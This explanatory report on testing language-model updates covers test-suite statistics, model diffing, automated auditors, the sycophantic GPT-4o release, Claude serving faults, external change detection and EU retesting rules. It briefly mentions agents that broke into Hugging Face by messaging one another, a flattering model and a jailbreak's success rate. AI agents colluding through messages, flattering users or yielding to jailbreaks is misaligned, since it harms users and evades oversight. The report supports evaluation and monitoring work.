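Testing one agent alone would not have shown what the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do by leaving one another messages. Someone who could read every agent's messages would have a much better chance of noticing what they were doing. But agents may belong to different parties with different safeguards, as *Pandora's Toolbox* points out, and then nobody sees the whole exchange.

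### Choosing which combinations to test

The simplest answer to the growing number of combinations is to allow fewer of them. A bank that permits only five configurations can test all five in full. It can also ban pairs of capabilities it knows to be dangerous together, such as reading messages from strangers and making payments without approval. Such a ban doesn't require testing the model, but it protects only against dangers that somebody has already identified.

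Testing the assembled product is better than testing its parts whenever the firm knows what the product will be. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues emphasise that two updates may both be present during a test without the agent ever using them together. They propose a monitor that checks a combination when the agent is about to act on it. In their experiments, the failure rate with the monitor was at most 1.27%, and between a fifth and a third of the agent's proposed actions had to be checked. Because this method does part of the testing while the product is in use, it depends on the monitor working every day.

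A firm with many possible configurations can choose the ones where a failure would cost most, or use a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every pair of options occurs at least once. Take an agent whose memory, instructions and tools can each be old or new. There are eight configurations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Memory | Instructions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old |
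| 2 | old | new | new |
| 3 | new | old | new |
| 4 | new | new | old |

In any two columns, each of the four possible pairs appears once. But no test has all three components new, so the array would miss all 18 three-way failures that the researchers found. Swapping "old" and "new" throughout gives another array of four tests that still covers every pair and includes the fully updated agent. This array suits a firm that plans to install all three updates. It would still miss a fault that appears only with new memory, new instructions and old tools, which matters if some customers delay the tool update.

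The savings grow quickly with the number of options. For 100 adapters that can each be on or off, ten tests are enough to cover every pair. But nine of those tests would load, on average, more than half of the adapters, and a model with 50 or 60 adapters loaded may fail for reasons unrelated to any particular pair. If users never load more than three at a time and the tests stay within that limit, each test covers at most three pairs, so the firm needs at least 4,950 / 3 = 1,650 tests. Covering arrays therefore work much better for settings that always have some value, such as the model version or the language, than for stacks of adapters.

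They also determine only which configurations to test. The tester still has to choose the prompts and run each one enough times to see a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs.

### When results for the parts are enough

Testing a part is most useful when the part fails. A donor model that answers most harmful requests, or a base model that fails under attack, is a poor starting point, and finding this out early avoids testing everything built from it. A pass is useful when the danger comes from one part alone and the other parts can't add to it.

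Some properties hold for the whole system because something outside the models enforces them. If a payment service refuses to let an account spend more than 100 dollars a day, that limit holds for any number of agents using the account. If the limit applies to each agent instead, ten agents can spend 1,000 dollars while each passes its test. More generally, according to Spera, joining safe agents is safe if no single ability leads to a forbidden result and every new ability follows from one earlier ability, never from a combination. An engineer can check this condition for a short list of tools with fixed permissions, but nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do.

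For merged weights and for conduct such as refusing or staying within an assignment, only an experiment could show that parts that are safe separately stay safe when combined. Researchers would fix the tests in advance, collect parts from different makers that all pass, and randomly choose combinations of two, three and more from those that people use. They would test each combination in full, with determined attacks as well as fixed prompts. As in the *Lumos* calculation, 300 combinations without a new failure would suggest a failure rate below 1%. The same number would produce four or five failures at the lowest rate that Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured for pairs.

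## Can an affordable test suite find what got worse?

A developer that tests the finished product after every change still has to decide how many tests to run. A few thousand may be enough to detect a drop in something the model does often, but detecting rare failures takes far more. A suite that measures more things also produces more false alarms.

### How many tests it takes

If a model passes 1,000 tests for a dangerous behaviour without a failure, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The same reasoning applies to the *Lumos* example, where 300 clean prompts ruled out a rate above 1%. At 0.3%, a service that received a million such requests a day would still fail 3,000 times a day. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided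 by the number of tests, so ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes 30,000 tests without a failure.

Comparing two versions is harder, because chance affects both results. Suppose the old version fails 0.1% of the time and the new one 0.2%. The tester wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. The usual formula for the number of tests per version is

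n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 to the 80% power. The answer is about 23,500 tests per version. With that many, the tester can expect 23 or 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. With 1,000 tests each, the expected numbers are one and two, and about 39% of the time the new version would show no more failures than the old.

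Whether a developer can afford this depends on how long each test takes. A multiple-choice question takes seconds, but 23,500 agent tasks that each last an hour take 2.7 years of machine time. Drops in common abilities can be found with far fewer tests. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 tests per version, or about 1,100 if the tester compares both versions' answers to the same questions, as in McNemar's test, and 13% of the answers are right in one version and wrong in the other.

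Running the same prompts again helps less than writing new ones. Suppose the 1,000 tests are 100 prompts run ten times each. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the extra runs add nothing, and seeing no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3%. Repeats are more useful for deciding whether a failure on one important prompt was chance. Detecting a fall in a prompt's pass rate from 90% to 70% takes about 60 runs of each version.

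A suite that measures many things also produces many false alarms. If each of 200 measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tester should expect about ten even when nothing has changed (200 × 0.05), and about half of them will look like improvements. The tester has to tell any real regressions apart from these false alarms.

The strictest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of measures. Each measure then has a limit of 0.025%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. But the correction raises the number of tests from 23,500 to about 61,000.

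Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a milder correction in 1995. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the measures the tester flags. For each measure, the tester calculates a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, and sorts the 200 values from smallest to largest. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the tester compares the smallest with 1 × 0.10 / 200 = 0.0005, the tenth with 10 × 0.10 / 200 = 0.005, and so on. The tester then flags the measure with the last value within its limit and all the measures before it.

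Testers can also rerun only the flagged measures on fresh prompts. Of ten false alarms, an average of 0.5 would be flagged again. But if each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real regression, only 64% of real regressions would be flagged both times.

Engineers quickly start to ignore a test suite's alerts after spending hours on reported faults and finding that the tests were wrong. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes tests of XLA, a compiler used for Google's AI chips, and calls even a 5% false-positive rate fatal for this reason.

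### Can the tests be aimed?

A developer would need far fewer tests if it could tell in advance which answers an update was likely to make worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such warning signs in real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They studied five updates between comparable models, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and treated a sixth, from Llama 2 to the much stronger Llama 3, as a special case.

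Negative flips were common. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, rose by 2.1 points, but the new model got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly. From Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, the score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 1.8 points, but the new model got wrong 55% of the problems that the old one had solved.

The simplest signal they tried was the new model's *confidence*, the probability it gave to its own answer. Other signals compared the new model with the old one. For example, *likelihood drift* measures how much less probable the new model's answer was under the old model, and *representation drift* measures how much the activations changed between the two.

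A signal could look useful merely because it repeats what confidence already shows. To prevent this, Sheng and Lu used an added-value test. They fitted a simple statistical model that predicted flips from confidence alone, added one more signal, and checked whether the predictions improved on items they had held back. They scored each version by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the ranges over the five main updates:

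| Test | Old correct answers that became wrong | Score from confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 25–29% | 0.82 to 0.85 | not measured |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 29–47% | 0.65 to 0.74 | not measured |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3–24% | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 5–55% | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
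| HumanEval, code | 10–25% | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP, code | 10–14% | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and likelihood drift helped most often with code and hard mathematics. But a signal that helped with one update could hurt with another, and combining signals rarely beat using the best single one. The code results are uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips on HumanEval.

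These scores apply only to questions the old model got right, and a company running a live service usually doesn't know which those are. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The score for likelihood drift fell less in some cases, such as from 0.74 to 0.72 on MBPP for the Llama 3.1 update.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Choosing at random would repair about 10% of the flips.

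| Update and test | Flips repaired using a comparison signal | Flips repaired using confidence | Change in accuracy with the comparison signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | none |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0% | +1.8 points |

The one clear gain comes from repairing five of 17 flips, and the researchers picked the signals after seeing the results. Going back to the old model also loses the answers that only the new model got right.

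Most of these signals can help a developer decide which answers a person should check, but not which tests to skip. Measuring confidence in the new answer requires running the new model, and the comparison signals require running both models. The old model's confidence is available before the new model runs. It ranked flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, but was close to guessing on HumanEval, at 0.44 to 0.64.

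Another approach, presented in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), uses the new training data to predict unintended behaviour before training. In one task with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, it forecast a 23.2% rate of unintended behaviour, and the rate after training was 63.4%. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings had predicted nothing. The method took between about a tenth and a quarter of the computing time that training took. A forecast this far off does not justify skipping a test, but the developer could have used it to decide which behaviour to test first.

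### The flattering GPT-4o

Precise measurement doesn't help if nobody measures what changed. The best-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what each kind of check had found.

Offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, covered mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, a live comparison in which a small number of users got the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag flattery, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery, although its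 researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the experts' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, it knew there was a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day. The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts.

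Adding more users to the A/B test would probably only have measured the same preference for the new version more precisely. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, but this had not caught the problem either. Its early assessment was that several changes in this update had each looked beneficial, but together may have made the model flatter users.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It said problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good, and that it would give more weight to the experts' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

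### Claude's serving faults

The three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 did not change the model's weights, so retesting the model in isolation would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and "canary" groups, which are small sets of users who get a change first. None of these revealed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

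The fault that sent requests to the wrong servers began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If misrouting turned half of the correct answers to those requests into wrong ones, a test score of 80% would fall by about 0.3 points, and detecting that drop would take roughly 250,000 tests of each version. The fault was still serious for some users, because anyone whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic, the share of requests misrouted rose to a peak of 16%. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted.

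The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after and even on whether debugging tools were on. A temporary repair from December 2024 had been hiding the fault. Anthropic removed that repair because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause.

Users had begun complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation until late in the month. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken software and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters, such as Thai script in an English reply.

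A specific test like that last check can need far fewer replies than a general score. A model that is working properly almost never puts stray Thai characters into an English answer, so a single case is enough to start an investigation. Even if only one reply in 1,000 had the fault, 3,000 replies would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### The Claude Code changes

The three changes that hurt Claude Code in March and April 2026 got past Anthropic's checks for different reasons.

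On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disagreed with this trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A larger test suite would not have settled whether the trade-off was worthwhile, because the existing tests had already found the loss in intelligence.

The fault that deleted the model's earlier reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic had meant to clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but the software cleared it again on every turn after that. Two unrelated experiments hid the fault from the company's staff, who took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the fault when it ran on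 Claude Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

The third change capped replies at 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer. The first tests missed the harm it did. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran its broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each line did, a method called *ablation*. The 3% drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A broader suite found the drop, which is good evidence for broad suites. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many prompts each contained, and in a large enough set some score will fall by 3% by chance. Chance is less likely here because the same drop appeared in two models and users were already complaining, although the other two changes had caused some of those complaints.

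Anthropic now runs a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of each line. It plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. For changes that might make the model less capable, it promised gradual releases and "soak periods", when it watches the effects before going further.

### Searching for differences nobody listed

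These suites could find only what somebody had thought to measure. *Model diffing* instead looks for any systematic difference between two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the models' activations.

The researchers fed the same text to two models and trained a separate network, a *crosscoder*, to rebuild both sets of activations from a list of 131,072 features. A feature is a recurring pattern that often corresponds to a recognisable idea. They reserved some features for each model to represent what the other lacked. A language model then explained each feature based on the texts that activated it. Finally, they strengthened or weakened the promising features to see whether the model's answers changed.

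Researchers comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B found a feature in Qwen that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Earlier research had led them to look for political features. But they had not expected to find a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controlled whether the model refused requests for copyrighted text. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

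Most features that seemed to belong to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on how the training started and how many features the researchers reserved. The party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but some narrower political features appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to identify possible differences that people then check.

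They suggest that model diffing could have flagged the flattering GPT-4o before release. This is possible, but their results don't settle it. In early trials, the method had trouble comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself, which is much closer to checking an ordinary update than comparing Qwen with Llama is. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) likewise notes that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes, and offers a version designed to detect them. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to possible next tokens. Differences in these probabilities can show what fine-tuning changed, even on unrelated text, before the change is visible in the answers.

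Simpler methods may do as well. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences between two models. An improved version did about as well as a method based on internal features, and its descriptions were usually more general. For agents, *Hodoscope* (2026) summarises the actions in many runs, groups similar ones and shows which are more common in one group of runs than in another. People then decide which of these actions are misbehaviour, since many are just different ways of doing the job. Such comparisons can't find faults that both versions share.

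Deciding whether a difference is a regression can be the hardest part. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 seemingly correct program repairs written by three AI systems. The software developers' full test suite showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated tests flagged 260 that behaved differently from a reference repair, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. People examined 77 of the flagged repairs and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

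### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model, forms theories about its behaviour and reports the patterns it finds. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often such reports are wrong. They gave auditors five tasks, such as finding the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Depending on the method, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

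To reduce this, they let the auditor spend half of its queries looking for patterns and used the other half to test them. They expressed the result of each test as an *e-value*, which works like the winnings of someone who starts with one dollar and bets that the pattern is real. If there is no pattern, the bettor can't expect to end up with more than the original dollar, so large winnings are evidence that it exists. To accept k patterns out of K candidates with a false discovery rate of at most α, each accepted pattern needs an e-value of at least

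K / (α × k)

With 50 candidates and a limit of 10%, a pattern accepted alone would need an e-value of at least 500, but if ten were accepted together, each would need only 50. Unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg method for p-values, this rule works no matter how the candidates are related, which suits an auditor that often proposes several versions of the same theory.

The correction reduced false discoveries to around 10%, but the auditors also made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of the lost true discoveries with a new method, DISCO, which doesn't fix the number of candidates beforehand.

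These experiments concerned patterns in one model at a time. To find regressions, an auditor would have to show that the new version does something more often than the old one. It would have to query both versions, and would probably need more queries, because a change in a rate is harder to establish than a pattern. The high share of false reports is still a good reason to test any auditor's findings on fresh prompts before a developer delays a release over them.

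### Gradual release as a test

Real use provides more tests than any laboratory can. If a service handles 100 million conversations a week and sends 1% of them to a new version, it collects 23,500 from that version in about four hours. Randomly assigning users to the new or old version also controls for other reasons complaints rise or fall, because both groups use the product on the same days and have the same growing expectations.

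But a developer that releases a model gradually still needs a way to recognise a failure. OpenAI's A/B test recorded users' approval but missed the model's flattery, and Anthropic's canary groups did not expose the serving faults. Automatic graders like those OpenAI uses in deployment simulation would help, but only with the kinds of failure they are built to detect. A gradual release also exposes real people to the fault, which a laboratory test does not.

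The waiting period has to be long enough as well. The developers' accounts show how long each fault lasted:

| Fault | Reached users | Fix or rollback began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | about 10 |
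| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Only two of the seven faults were being removed within a week, even though most of the seven affected far more people than a trial group would contain. When faults are this hard to see, a soak period of a few days would mostly give false reassurance. Flattery was easier to notice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users, and with that many people the problem was obvious within days. A few thousand users who had been asked about flattery might have noticed it just as quickly.

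### A record of catches and misses

Test suites are good at finding large drops in abilities that somebody already measures, and specific faults that a healthy model almost never shows. They are poor at finding small increases in rare failures, because that takes many tests. They also miss faults that depend on conditions the tests don't reproduce, such as an idle session or a particular group of servers, and changes in manner that nobody has a measure for, such as flattery. More prompts would help find the rare failures but would not have caught the idle-session fault or the flattery.

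This judgement rests mostly on public failures. When a suite catches a regression, the developer usually fixes it and nobody outside hears about it, so the published cases make suites look worse than they are. Those cases also leave out faults that the suite missed and users never noticed, which makes suites look better.

A better record would cover every update, including the uneventful ones. For each, the developer would publish which tests it ran and how many times, which alarms they raised, and how many of those were real. It would also list regressions found later, with the dates and whether any existing test could have found them. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) is a partial example. It is a dated public log of the serving faults, but it covers a single incident and not the changes that went well. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) comes closer, though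 for ordinary software. It reports that almost all the alarms from Meta's automatically generated tests were false. Discarding the lowest-scoring alarms saved 70% of the human work without, its authors believe, losing any real catches.

Comparing the results of two independent methods can give a rough estimate of how many regressions nobody has found. Suppose a test suite finds 30 real regressions in a year of updates and an automated auditor finds 20, with 10 found by both. The suite found half of the auditor's regressions. If it also found half of all regressions, there were about 60, of which 20 are still unknown. This estimate is probably too low, because both methods tend to find the same obvious regressions.

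Developers could also test the suite by planting regressions. One team would damage copies of a model in known ways, for example by weakening its refusals or deleting its earlier reasoning in long sessions. Another team would run the normal suite on the damaged copies and some intact ones, without knowing which were which or what had changed. The suite would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted regressions to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such regressions. The results on the intact copies would show how often it raises a false alarm. The planted regressions would have to resemble real ones, and the best place to find examples is the public record of regressions that testing missed.

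## Who learns that a model has changed, and who must test it again?

A developer knows when it updates a language model and can rerun its tests then, but its customers may not know about the update. A customer with excellent tests for its own use of the model could still run them only after the replies have gone wrong.

### What happened to GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known attempt to measure such a change from outside, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether a number was prime. According to the first results, which Gizmodo reported, GPT-4 got nearly every answer right in March but only 2.4% right in June. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made its model worse.

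Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks and one that always answered "no" would get none. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost everything composite. They thought the update had changed the model's behaviour, mostly by replacing one guess with another, but they saw no evidence that it had reduced the model's capability.

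Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June score is about what guessing would give, but the March score seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

The choice of composites probably explains most of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are divisible by 2 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. A model that called a number composite only if it was divisible by 2 or 5 would get all the primes and 67% of the first set of composites right, or about 84% overall. It would get every composite in the second set wrong. This doesn't prove that the March version worked that way, but one of its answers included the false claim that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

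The share of runnable code fell from 52% to 10% because the newer model put extra text around its code, which broke other software. When Chen and colleagues removed that text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March, so the programs themselves had improved.

Some declines came from changes in the model's behavior rather than the design of the test. On a second arithmetic task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, apparently because the June version had stopped writing out its steps even when asked to. The average answer to the prime question shrank from 638 characters to four. GPT-4 also improved in some ways. When prompted with a popular jailbreak, it answered 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June.

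James Zou, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the distinction between behaviour and capability is little comfort to a customer whose product has stopped working. Such a customer first needs to find out that something has changed.

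### Detecting a change from outside

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats whether a model has changed as a statistical question. The tester compares replies from the service with replies from a trusted reference, such as the original weights of an open model running on the tester's own computer. For a closed model, the reference can be earlier replies from the same service.

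Replies vary by chance, so the tester can't simply check whether they match. The method instead measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates

D = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

If both sets come from the same model, a reply should resemble replies from the other set as much as those from its own, and D should be near zero. Suppose that two reference replies agree at 20 positions on average, two service replies at 22, and a reference reply and a service reply at 18. D is then 20 + 22 − (2 × 18) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles all the replies into two new groups, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the tester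 concludes that the models differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking (adding a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-made), so it could catch a typical change of this kind about three times in four. It also caught fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 examples. This worked even when the model was trained on computer code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia, which fits the earlier evidence that training on one subject affects answers about others.

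In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of the published weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and the replies from one service differed from the real Llama's about as much as GPT-3.5's did. No audit cost more than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider learned of the results before publication.

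A failed test shows that the replies have changed, but not that they have got worse. On programming tasks, the measured distance correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy. The customer still has to test the model on the task itself.

### Cheaper alarms

Collecting ten replies to each of 25 prompts is cheap for one audit but expensive if repeated every hour. Some services also return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. These contain much more information than the token the software picked. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" repeatedly and checked whether the average log probabilities of the reply's first token had changed.

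*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the tokens the service returns. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, the service normally returns the same first token every time a prompt is repeated, but on a border input it sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the two appears.

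The researchers made small changes to open models to compare the methods. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a changed copy as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What the service must return | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, 2025 comparison | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities, 2025 comparison | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
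| Model equality testing at temperature zero, 2026 comparison | Text | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs, 2026 comparison | One token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The two comparisons used different sets of models and changes, so small differences between their scores mean little. The difference in cost is large enough to make continuous checking possible for a small firm or a university.

In real use, the log-probability method found 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months, or fewer than one per service per year. Almost all affected open models. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The border-input method found lasting changes in eight of 53 services within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these. On 29 January, the company had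 begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many weights. It had announced the switch only in the changelog, so customers who didn't read it would not have been told.

These alarms work best on open models from independent hosts and are much harder to use on the most advanced closed models. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. Border inputs need a low temperature, but Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, and OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks more expensive.

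A dishonest provider could also try to recognise test queries and use the advertised model only for those. For this reason, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to work with ordinary-looking prompts. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the tester gets one reply to each prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the advertised model, then ranks the service's reply among them by the probability the trusted copy assigns to it. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many very high or very low ranks suggest a substitution.

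Changes that affect only a few requests are harder to catch. The Claude routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its first weeks, so fifteen independent queries would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one misrouted request. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the case where a provider deliberately sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the replies a little, while substitution adds a few replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The method therefore looks for those unlikely replies instead of comparing averages.

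### What providers promise

Providers make their clearest promises about retirement, when a snapshot stops working. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for what looks like a generally available model, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list of retirements.

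Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Opus 4.5 got 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Anthropic also gives an earliest possible retirement date, usually a year after release. It emails customers who use the model through its own API, but customers who use Claude through a cloud company may have a different schedule and have to check it themselves.

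Both companies advise customers to test the replacement before they switch, and Google Cloud tells customers to test all their mission-critical features. Sixty days is enough to rerun an existing test suite, but it may not be enough for a hospital that has to write the tests, rewrite its instructions and get approval for a changed product. A fine-tuned OpenAI model shuts down on the same date as the model it is based on, so its owner also has to repeat the fine-tuning. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's self-service customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs.

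These notice periods don't cover changes the provider can make while keeping the same snapshot, such as new safety filters or serving software. To learn of those changes, a customer needs either a contract that requires notice or an alarm of the kind described above.

### When the law requires another test

Developers decide for themselves when to retest a model, but several laws now set triggers too. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original.

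According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the modification has to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the amount of computing is an "indicative criterion" for that. The threshold uses computing, which is easier to measure than the change itself. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that even then, their duties cover only the modification.

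The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Its later versions count as the same model, however much training it adds. For the most powerful models, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice fills part of this gap. A developer that signs the code must update its safety report when it has reason to think its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools and more computing time per answer can all have this effect. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

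The Code allows less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already fully assessed. The new model must create no materially different route to serious harm, must score no more than negligibly higher on lightweight benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, and must have no known difference in design, behavior or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk. This is a better test than computing power because it is based on the model's own properties. But it covers only known differences, so it could miss emergent misalignment, which would not appear on a capability benchmark and which a developer would not know about without looking for it.

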